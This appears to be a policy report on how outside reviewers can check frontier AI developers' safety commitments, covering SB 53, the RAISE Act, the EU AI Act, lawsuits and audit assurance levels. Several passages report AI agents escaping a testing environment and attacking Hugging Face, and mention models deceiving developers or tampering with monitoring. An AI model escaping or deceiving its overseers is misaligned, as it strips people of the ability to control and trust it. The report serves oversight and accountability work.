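The Department of War, formerly the Defense Department, suspended the second phase on July 13, 2026, before it began. In *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), the department argued that the cost of compliance was driving innovative companies out of defense work. Contractors must still protect the data and assess themselves, and the government will assess some of them directly.

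More than 1,100 responses followed, and over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). The responses came from contractors who would have had to pay for the assessments. The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, also wanted the program to rely less on assessments of a company's security at a single point in time. In late October, the task force reviewing CMMC outlined short- and medium-term steps for the program, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

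The stated objection to outside assessment was based on its cost and bureaucracy, not on evidence that self-assessments were accurate. This objection is much weaker for frontier AI, where only about a dozen companies, several of them among the richest in the world, have published safety frameworks. But Davies's concern about timing still applies, because readers may learn little about a model trained in June from a review of its developer in January.

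### SolarWinds' Security Statement

SolarWinds, a Texas company that makes software for managing computer networks, told customers in a "Security Statement" on its website that it followed the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, had a strong password policy and gave employees access only to what they needed for their jobs. The statement was much like a short, public Current Profile, but without ratings or evidence.

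In December 2020, investigators discovered that hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' Orion software and used it to break into government agencies and businesses. The US government attributed the attack to Russian intelligence. In October 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, sued SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, for fraud.

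The SEC compared the Security Statement with the company's internal assessments. In a 2018 presentation, an engineer had called the company's remote access setup "not very secure". Brown had warned in his own presentations that access to critical systems and data was "inappropriate". The SEC could make this comparison without inspecting the company's computers because the company had described its security differently to customers and to its own managers.

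On July 18, 2024, Judge Paul Engelmayer of the federal court in Manhattan dismissed most of the case. He ruled that the company's press releases, blog posts and podcasts had praised its security in terms too general for investors to rely on. He also rejected the claims about its warnings to investors and its first reports of the attack. He dismissed another claim because the law on internal accounting controls covers financial accounting, not cybersecurity.

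The judge allowed the fraud claims based on the Security Statement to proceed, finding that the SEC had adequately alleged that the statement was materially misleading about access controls and passwords. SolarWinds had made specific claims on these subjects that someone could compare with its records.

A claim to follow the NIST framework would be harder to test, because NIST sets no minimum score. An organization can use the CSF diligently, find that its security is terrible, and still truthfully tell customers that it follows the framework. An AI developer that says only that it "follows" a risk management standard gives a reviewer equally little to check.

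The ruling did not establish that SolarWinds had misled anyone, because at that stage the judge had to assume that the SEC's factual allegations were true. The company denied wrongdoing. In July 2025, the two sides told the court that they had reached a settlement in principle. On November 20, 2025, the SEC dropped the case for good, without a trial or a penalty. It said the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case.

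Outside reviewers would also struggle to repeat the comparison. The SEC could demand internal presentations and emails, and it brought its case after one of the most damaging hacks in US history. Before the attack, a customer who read the Security Statement could not know what SolarWinds' engineers were telling their managers.

The SEC could at least argue that the statement was false, because SolarWinds had written it in the present tense. If the company had published the same sentences as a Target Profile, the internal presentations would have shown only that it had not yet reached its goals.

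## Targets, promises, factual claims and legal duties

A developer's wording determines what evidence a reviewer would need to show that a statement is false. AI developers' safety frameworks and the reports they publish with new models mix aims, conditional promises and claims about current practice, often on the same page. A law can also attach a duty to any of these.

| Kind | Typical form | What would show that it was false or broken |
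|---|---|---|
| Aim | "We intend to do Y" | The developer had no such intention when it wrote the sentence |
| Conditional promise | "If X happens, we will do Y by time T" | X happened while the promise was in force, and the developer had not done Y by time T |
| Claim about practice | "We do Y" or "We have done Y" | The developer was not doing Y, or had not done it, when it made the claim |
| Legal duty | "A developer must do Y" | The law covered this developer and this model, and the developer did not do Y |

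### Aims, promises and claims

An aim commits a developer at most to trying. If a company writes that it intends to build better monitoring and hasn't done so a year later, it may have changed its mind, lost the staff or found the work harder than it expected. To show that the statement was false when written, a reviewer would need evidence of what the company's managers intended at the time, such as an email from the same week agreeing never to fund the work. Similarly, a developer that misses a goal in its Target Profile has not broken a promise.

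*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) expresses an aim of this kind. Kaplan, writing as Anthropic's chief science officer, is "eager to collaborate" with other developers on shared measures for pacing AI development. This statement is true if Kaplan meant it, even if the developers never agree on any measures.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that developers tend to commit to "developing" safeguards in their safety frameworks instead of specifying them in advance. Developers typically describe open research questions when they discuss loss of control, where a model escapes the control of the people running it. Most also use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. A company that writes that it "may consider" a pause promises less than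 one that says it intends to pause, because it keeps its word even if it never considers pausing.

A conditional promise gives a reviewer more to check only if someone can tell whether the condition holds. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes an unusually clear condition in the framework that xAI published in August 2025. xAI could not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Anyone with access to the model and the test can measure that. Google's framework, as Gallagher quotes it, requires new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Google initially judges which increases are material. Anthropic's 30-day deadline for analyzing the risks of internal models also runs from the company's own determination.

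To establish a breach, a reviewer needs to know which wording was in force, whether the commitment's condition was met, when the deadline fell and what the developer had done by then. If the reviewer does not know whether the condition was met, inaction is not evidence of a breach. For example, a company that has promised to stop training any model that can design a pandemic virus keeps that promise without taking any action as long as it has no such model.

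Developers therefore have a reason to decide that a condition does not hold. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, wrote that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Gallagher reports that Karnofsky doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. But a reviewer who checks only whether the safeguards matched the finding about capabilities would not examine the finding itself, where the pressure was greatest.

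A claim about current practice is already true or false when a company makes it, because it doesn't depend on a condition or a future event. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026, it wrote in the model's safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards" because it had classified the model as High capability in cybersecurity. System records showing that the safeguards were switched off at the time would prove the claim false, but such records are inside the company. Whether OpenAI activated every safeguard that its framework required is a separate question, which critics dispute.

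Some sentences are both factual claims and promises. For example, OpenAI says that it does not deploy a "High" model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. The present tense makes this sound like a description of current practice, but it is also a rule for future deployments. Deploying such a model without sufficiently reducing the risks could make the description false if it happened before the sentence was written, or breach the rule if it happened afterwards. A reviewer should therefore enter the sentence twice, as a claim and as a promise.

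The three kinds also go in different places in a profile. Aims fit the goals column of a Target Profile as NIST designed it. Promises need extra columns for the condition, the deadline and the version of the framework. Claims about practice go in the Current Profile, in a separate column for what the developer says. Putting them in the column for observed practice would assume they are true.

### What California's SB 53 changes

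A law can turn a developer's existing promise into a legal duty, even if the wording stays the same. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, does this for safety frameworks. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Previously, a developer that broke a promise in its framework risked little more than embarrassment. It now also risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it.

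The law defines two tiers of developer. A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations). A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

| Provision | Other frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
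| Publish basic facts about each new model on release | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Write, publish and comply with a framework | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments with each new model | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
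| Civil penalties under the law | No | Yes |

As the last row shows, a start-up that trained a frontier model and lied about its dangers would violate SB 53, but the law's penalty clause covers only large frontier developers.

A framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the protections it applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks from models it uses internally. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

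The Legislature gave legal force to whatever each developer chooses to write, without setting capability thresholds or specifying which protections should follow from them. In Homewood and colleagues' terms, California can punish a failure of compliance but has mostly left adequacy to the developers. Some critics want laws that set minimum standards.

This arrangement makes a promise riskier to publish than an aim. If a framework requires a company to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, skipping a test could cost the company $1 million. If the framework describes such tests as something the company may consider, it is hard to see how the company could violate it, so a cautious lawyer would probably recommend the second wording.

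Even for a firm promise, the size of the risk is uncertain. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation "remains legally unclear". Suppose a company promises to test each of its five deployed models every three months and then tests none of them for a year. It could have committed one violation, five (one for each model) or twenty (one for each missed test), so the maximum penalty could range from $1 million to $20 million.

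SB 53 also requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This helps with a weakness of NIST's method, which lets an organization close a gap by quietly lowering its target. A developer covered by SB 53 can still lower its target, but it must do so publicly and give a reason. The law does not require the reason to be sound, or require developers to keep old versions online. It also does not specify which version binds a developer between adopting a change and publishing it, so a reviewer should record both dates.

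### False statements and confidential reports

SB 53 also regulates claims about practice. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they have implemented or complied with their frameworks. The law exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest but unreasonable belief is not enough.

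Lawmakers added the exception late, in amendments that also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Because of the exception, proving that a statement was false is not enough to win a case. A developer could answer that its managers had relied on an internal report that turned out to be wrong. The National Archives employee who disabled an account was in a similar position, since the employee could not have known that a script had switched it back on.

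A comment in *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* raises the opposite worry, that the rule will discourage companies from talking about catastrophic risk at all, since a company that says nothing can't mislead anyone. That seems plausible for interviews and blog posts. But when large developers deploy a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps they took to fulfill their framework for that model.

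Those summaries are the closest thing in the law to a Current Profile. They describe what the developer did for one model and refer to the framework it was supposed to follow, and the rule against false statements covers them. But the developer writes them itself, and may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must generally describe what it removed and why, and must keep the original for five years.

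The state also receives information that the public does not. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The Legislature exempted these summaries from the state's public records law, along with reports of critical safety incidents and certain reports from whistleblowers. SB 53 protects whistleblowers from retaliation if they work on managing the risk of such incidents. From January 2027, state officials will report each year on the incidents and the whistleblower reports, but only in anonymized and aggregated form.

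Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can count without any injury, but only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Late amendments limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm.

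*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, calls this a mistake. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it in August 2026.

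### Which document the law covers

A developer with two frameworks may owe a legal duty under one and not the other. Gallagher reports that shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework designed to satisfy the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. Gallagher describes the compliance framework as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding protections attached to them. If that is right, a reviewer who checked Anthropic's practice against the compliance framework would be using the less substantial of the two documents.

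The voluntary policy may have legal force. The California Legislature defined a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy arguably fits that description too, and the statute does not expressly let a developer choose which of its documents counts. However, the law refers throughout to "a" framework in the singular, and a court might accept the document that the developer published for that purpose.

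SB 53's rule on false statements covers any statement about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the statement appears. Suppose Anthropic wrote in its voluntary policy that it had already installed a safeguard on a frontier model, and it had not. That statement could violate SB 53 even if the policy was not Anthropic's legal framework. In that case, a promise in the same policy to install the safeguard next year might not be enforceable under SB 53. So when a company has a voluntary policy separate from its legal framework, the law may cover the policy's claims about practice more firmly than its promises.

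### The 10^26 threshold

All of these duties depend on whether a developer has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic has cast doubt on using that threshold to identify the most capable models. In early December 2026, its chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that had pushed the frontier of capabilities, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reported the statement, along with his remark that people tend to overestimate how much computing power Anthropic uses.

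Anthropic's figure and the total used in SB 53 seem to be comparable, because both include reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good results). In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) notes that Anthropic's figure includes it. SB 53's total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A model that took 7 × 10^25 operations in its first training run and 2 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning would stay under the limit, at 9 × 10^25. If the developer later added another 2 × 10^25, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26, and the result would be a frontier model.

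If so, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were not frontier models under California law. SB 53 probably still applies to Anthropic, because a company becomes a frontier developer by training, or starting to train, a single model above the limit, and "most" allows exceptions. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov argues that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more. The statement was also about released models, and 机器之心 counts three unreleased internal Anthropic models from August to November 2026. SB 53 applies to the models a developer trains, whether or not it releases them.

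The threshold matters more for individual models. SB 53 requires developers to have a framework that applies to their frontier models, and the duties to publish risk summaries and report incidents cover only those models. The Legislature encouraged developers to report incidents involving smaller models but did not require it. Anthropic could therefore have all of these duties for one Claude model and none for another released in the same month, even if the second was more capable than any model that existed when the law passed.

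Developers can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which lets the small model pick up abilities at much lower cost. The Legislature also did not say whether the operations used for the larger model count toward the smaller one's total.

An outside reviewer can't measure any of this. A reviewer who relied on public estimates of Claude's training computation would apparently have concluded that SB 53 covered some models it didn't cover. Before calling a broken promise a violation of the law, a reviewer needs the developer's own figure for the model's training computation, or at least the developer's acknowledgment that the law applies to the model.

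By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and of the two kinds of developer to keep up with the technology. Among other factors, it must consider whether people other than the developer could verify who is covered. The Legislature would have to pass any changes.

### New York and the European Union

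New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so a reviewer should not count it as a source of duties for conduct in 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, after agreeing with lawmakers to amend it, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026.

New York's original RAISE Act bill applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the final version adopts California's definition of covered models. A Claude model below California's threshold will therefore also be below New York's.

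The main duty is also familiar. Large frontier developers must implement, publish and adhere to a framework, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Penalties are capped at $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York differs in who can interpret the duty. Hochul had complained that the original bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amended act lets the New York Department of Financial Services write rules as well as enforce them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department could use that power to settle in advance some questions that California has left to the courts, such as how to count violations.

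The European Union has gone further in deciding what a framework should contain. Its AI Act places obligations on companies that offer general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that put it in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be outside SB 53 but would normally fall under the European rules.

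Companies can demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Its safety and security chapter is for developers of models with systemic risk. According to Stelling and colleagues, signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria for risk management. Signing is voluntary, but a company that declines must still meet the Act's obligations some other way.

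For a reviewer, the code's advantage over SB 53 is that a signatory does not write its target entirely by itself, since its framework has to meet criteria that someone else set. But sending a framework to the AI Office does not make it public, whereas California requires publication. If a company's European framework differs from its Californian one, outsiders may be able to check only the Californian one.

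The AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Act as adopted did not let the European Commission fine providers of these models until August 2, 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, that would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for a single violation.

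### Consumer protection law and the first lawsuits

Older laws against misleading the public have no threshold for computing power. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Under its 1983 policy, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about a matter likely to affect their choices. The company need not have intended to mislead anyone.

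A false claim about current practice is the simplest case of deception. The FTC has also long treated broken promises in privacy policies as deceptive, so a broken promise in a safety framework could count as deceptive too. A stated aim would be much harder to challenge unless the company never intended to pursue it.

The requirement that a statement affect consumers' choices may exclude many commitments that matter for safety. Many people would choose a chatbot because its developer said it kept their conversations private, but few would do so because the developer had promised to publish a risk analysis of an internal model within 30 days. The FTC also generally can't fine a company for its first deceptive statement. It more often obtains an order forbidding the conduct and can then seek penalties if the company violates the order.

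In autumn 2026, the FTC used its investigative powers to issue demands that compel Anthropic and OpenAI to provide evidence. Such demands do not mean that the agency has found a violation.

Two lawsuits in November 2026 used California's own consumer protection law, the Unfair Competition Law, against AI developers. On November 16, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. The title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites that law and the state's public nuisance law, but not SB 53. Neither of the laws it cites requires the state to show how many operations went into training a model.

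Like the SEC in its case against SolarWinds, the state compares what OpenAI told the public with what it knew and did. According to the state, OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and with constant oversight. The state alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its AI agents had escaped the testing environment. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, from Hugging Face.

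The assurances were claims about practice, so the state doesn't have to prove that any condition held or that any deadline passed. The state also alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies. Outsiders would have had trouble discovering such a breach, because they can't compare a company's conduct with a policy they have never read.

No court has ruled on these allegations. Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* that OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state seemed to be singling the company out for a problem that all the major AI labs have found, and added that the company took misalignment seriously. Pusateri may be right about how common the problem is, but his reply does not address whether OpenAI described its testing accurately.

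Four days before the state sued, Public Citizen and three other advocacy groups filed their own suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks for court orders rather than penalties. Private groups cannot sue for penalties under SB 53, so the older Unfair Competition Law gives them a way into court that SB 53 does not.

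Even California's attorney general has had difficulty getting evidence from OpenAI. Bonta's office served the company with a subpoena in late September, according to the office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state says OpenAI has answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties. OpenAI did, however, tell the office that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

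## Observed practice: what evidence a reviewer can get

Most outside reviewers, unlike California's attorney general, can't compel a developer to hand over anything. They have to fill in the Current column of a profile with what the company publishes, what they can test for themselves, and what the company or its staff agree to show them.

### Four classes of source

Homewood and colleagues divide the evidence for a compliance review into four classes. Structural sources show how a company intends to govern itself, and procedural sources show how it turns those intentions into procedures. Operational sources show what staff do day to day. Technical sources come from the models and the computer systems around them.

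Suppose a developer has promised to test every new model before release for its ability to help make biological weapons. A reviewer might find the following evidence about that promise.

| Class | Typical sources | Evidence about the promise | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Published reports, organization charts, board minutes, interviews with executives | A public report stating that the company tested the model | That anyone ran the test |
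| Procedural | Process documents, internal reports, approval emails | A test plan, and an email approving the release | That the testing went as the documents describe |
| Operational | Staff interviews, meetings, walkthroughs of a task | A tester demonstrating each step | That staff worked the same way before the reviewer arrived |
| Technical | Test results, system logs, the reviewer's own tests | Logs giving the time of each test run | That managers considered the results before approving the release |

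Homewood and colleagues list 24 sources and rate only two as public: whatever the company publishes, and access to its models through an API, the interface that lets customers' software send requests to a model. An outsider could use the API to check xAI's limit on how often its models may lie. But they would be testing the model as it is today, with its current safeguards, and would learn nothing about the tests xAI ran before release.

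A reviewer can also contact outside parties that a developer mentions. If a company reports that a laboratory tested its model for three weeks, the reviewer can ask the laboratory whether it did. Homewood and colleagues consider such inquiries low in confidentiality, although the laboratory may have signed an agreement that stops it from answering.

A reviewer needs the company's cooperation to use the remaining sources. Internal documents can confirm that a procedure exists, but they leave out habits and unwritten rules. Staff who expect a reviewer to read their messages may also move sensitive discussions elsewhere. Interviews and walkthroughs can reveal the habits that documents leave out.

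People can be wrong about their own systems, though, as at the National Archives. System logs can reveal such errors but rarely explain decisions. A log may show that a model's biological weapons evaluation finished on May 3, but not whether the executives who approved its release on May 4 had read the result. To learn both, a reviewer needs the log and the minutes of the meeting where they approved the release.

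The reviewer must also decide what evidence would satisfy each commitment. Homewood and colleagues give the example of keeping a model's safety case accurate after release. (A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.) They break this commitment into five yes-or-no checks, such as whether two team members are assigned to monitor the safety case and whether the company reviews possible threats every quarter. The reviewer then carries out a random selection of such checks.

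Another option resembles the CSF more closely. The company describes five maturity levels for each process and chooses a target, often level 3, and the reviewer compares the current level with the target. In forecasting when models will reach dangerous capabilities, for example, a company at level 1 makes few or no forecasts, while a company at level 3 makes them consistently and uses them in management decisions. Homewood and colleagues think this probably goes beyond a compliance review, since a company has to define several levels when only one of them determines whether it complies. Yes-or-no checks therefore suit promises better, and maturity levels suit aims, where a reader wants to know how far the company has come.

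### What public evidence alone has shown

Sixteen technology companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, most of them in 2023. They promised, among other things, to have people try to make their models misbehave before release, to protect unreleased model weights and to report publicly on what their models can do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined how much of this the companies had demonstrably done.

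In one study, a research team broke the commitments into 30 indicators and scored each company 1 or 0 on each one, using only material the company itself had released by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The team attributes much of the disagreement to vague wording. For example, the companies had promised to work on "protecting children" without saying how much work would be enough.

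The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%, but it signed in July 2024, so it had only five months to publish anything. The weakest area was the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

A zero meant that the researchers had not found enough public evidence, not that the company had done nothing. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, so a company could keep the other seven without saying so publicly. A company that guards its weights well has some reason not to describe its protections, because a description could help a thief. If it did not describe them, it would get the same zero as a company that kept its weights on an unprotected server.

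Security does not justify everything companies leave undisclosed, though. Wang and colleagues point out that at least one company had publicly met each of the indicators on weight security, so the others could probably disclose more than they did. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments, explaining what they did about each one.

High scores could also mislead. The average for marking AI-generated content was 92%, partly because companies whose models made no audio or images passed automatically. Among the eight companies with such models, it was 84%. The researchers also gave credit for a constructive step even when a company did other things that worked against it. For example, Meta's partnerships with child-safety organizations earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child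 sexual exploitation.

A reviewer filling in a Current Profile could avoid some of these problems by using four entries instead of two: evidence that the company follows a practice, evidence that it doesn't, no public evidence, and not applicable. Most of the zeros for weight security would then become "no public evidence", a more accurate and less damning entry.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) draws on a wider range of evidence, including journalism, safety benchmarks and a 35-question survey of the companies. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence up to June 3, 2026. The experts chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades for each area and then averaged the area grades.

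| Company | Overall grade (score) | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | No |
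| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | No |

The overall grades mix targets with practice. The grades for safety frameworks are based on the published texts, with indicators from SaferAI, a nonprofit that scores such texts. The experts also criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their promises to pause development. Weakening those promises changed the companies' targets but may not have changed their practice at the time. The grades for risk assessment focus on "implemented assessments, not stated commitments", so they are more useful for a Current Profile.

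Another researcher could not fully reproduce any of these grades, because the institute keeps each expert's grades confidential and the experts used different weights. Wang and colleagues released a justification for every score, so their results are easier to check, but those results are much older.

The institute acknowledges it struggles to distinguish companies that disclose little from companies that do little. It also cannot verify what companies report, so it has to assume that official reports are true. It did not try to grade spending on the security of model weights, because companies rarely publish that information. Wang and colleagues gave eleven companies a zero on the same subject. A zero gives a careful but secretive company a reason to publish more, though it is less fair to that company than no grade.

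Companies can draw criticism by answering questions that others don't. OpenAI was the only company to tell the institute how its outside testing related to its own use of a model. It disclosed that outside testers finished only after "some period of broad internal use", and the experts criticized it for this. Companies that did not disclose this information gave the experts less to criticize, although their practice may have been worse.

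The four companies that didn't answer the survey received four of the five lowest grades, but this doesn't show that not answering lowered their grades. Z.ai answered the survey and scored only 0.01 higher than Alibaba Cloud, one of the four.

In a statement quoted in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral objected that the index penalizes companies that let anyone download their models, since Mistral's customers can build in the safety controls they need. This objection to the standard is reasonable for some indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has not published the safety framework it promised at the Seoul summit. Axios also notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risks, and that its panel includes several people who share its concerns. Readers who distrust the grades for that reason can still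 use the evidence the institute publishes with them.

### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit of an AI developer deserves. Greater access reduces how much an auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | Typical access | Duration and rough cost | Confidence it supports | What it can still miss |
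|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of a model through an API, with some filters switched off; selected documents; interviews with key staff | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | No glaring problems in one system | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Partial access to the insides of key models; samples of logs; records of decisions; interviews across the company | Months; $1 million or more | Conclusions that depend mainly on direct evidence | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
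| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any decision | Several years; several million dollars a year | Conclusions that are very likely true | Highly sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Conclusions that hold even if the company tries to cheat | Completely new methods of evasion |

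Brundage and colleagues call the cost estimates very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January they expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of 2026, if companies and auditors invested in it. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

An AAL-1 audit is poorly suited to checking whether a company keeps its commitments, because it cannot detect gaps between documentation and practice. It might support the conclusion that auditors spent three weeks with a model and found no evidence that it could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That is valuable information about the model, but for most of the developer's commitments, the auditor would still rely on the developer's own account.

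AAL-2 is the lowest level at which auditors can find such gaps, and only in the areas they examine. They might repeat a company's internal tests, get the same results, and confirm from its records that it followed its release procedure for one model. A reviewer could enter these findings in a profile as observed practice, but only for that release, because auditors at this level assume that their samples are representative and that nobody at the company is actively deceiving them.

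Even a sound finding can go out of date within days if the company changes the model or the software around it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to list the conditions each finding depends on, and to withdraw it automatically when those conditions no longer hold. An entry in a Current Profile needs the same information, or at least a date and the model version.

Fortune's *former openai policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) compares the lowest audit level, AAL-1, to the outside evaluations that AI companies were already using. AVERI, the institute in the headline, published the proposal when it launched. It exists mainly to encourage audits, and Miles Brundage wrote in *The Launch of AVERI* that it would run some pilots but not try to become the main auditor.

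Since then, outsiders have done several projects with access the public lacks. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and METR published a detailed report in late August. METR has also reviewed part of one of Anthropic's Risk Reports. In October 2026, METR reported that a test of OpenAI's internal monitoring had found gaps that outsiders would have had little chance of discovering from published documents. Each project covered one incident, report or system rather than a developer's whole safety framework.

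On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, for the first phase of an assessment program inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the program falls short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September, which was embedded evaluators with the same access as employees. The agreements are evidence that OpenAI has arranged for outside scrutiny, but they provide no findings for a Current Profile until the assessors report.

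### Reviewers, timing and disclosure

Homewood and colleagues compare six kinds of firm that could carry out a compliance review. None of the six combines a high level of AI expertise with long experience of such reviews.

| Possible reviewer | AI expertise | Experience of compliance reviews | Ability to handle sensitive information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) | Low | High | High |
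| AI evaluation firms, such as METR | High | Low | Medium |
| Consulting firms | Low | Low | High |
| AI audit firms | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Security audit firms | Low | Medium | High |
| Law firms | Low | Medium | Medium |

An accounting firm could run the review and hire an evaluation firm to judge whether the company tested its models properly. This would cost more than using one firm, and if the review missed something important, each firm could blame the other.

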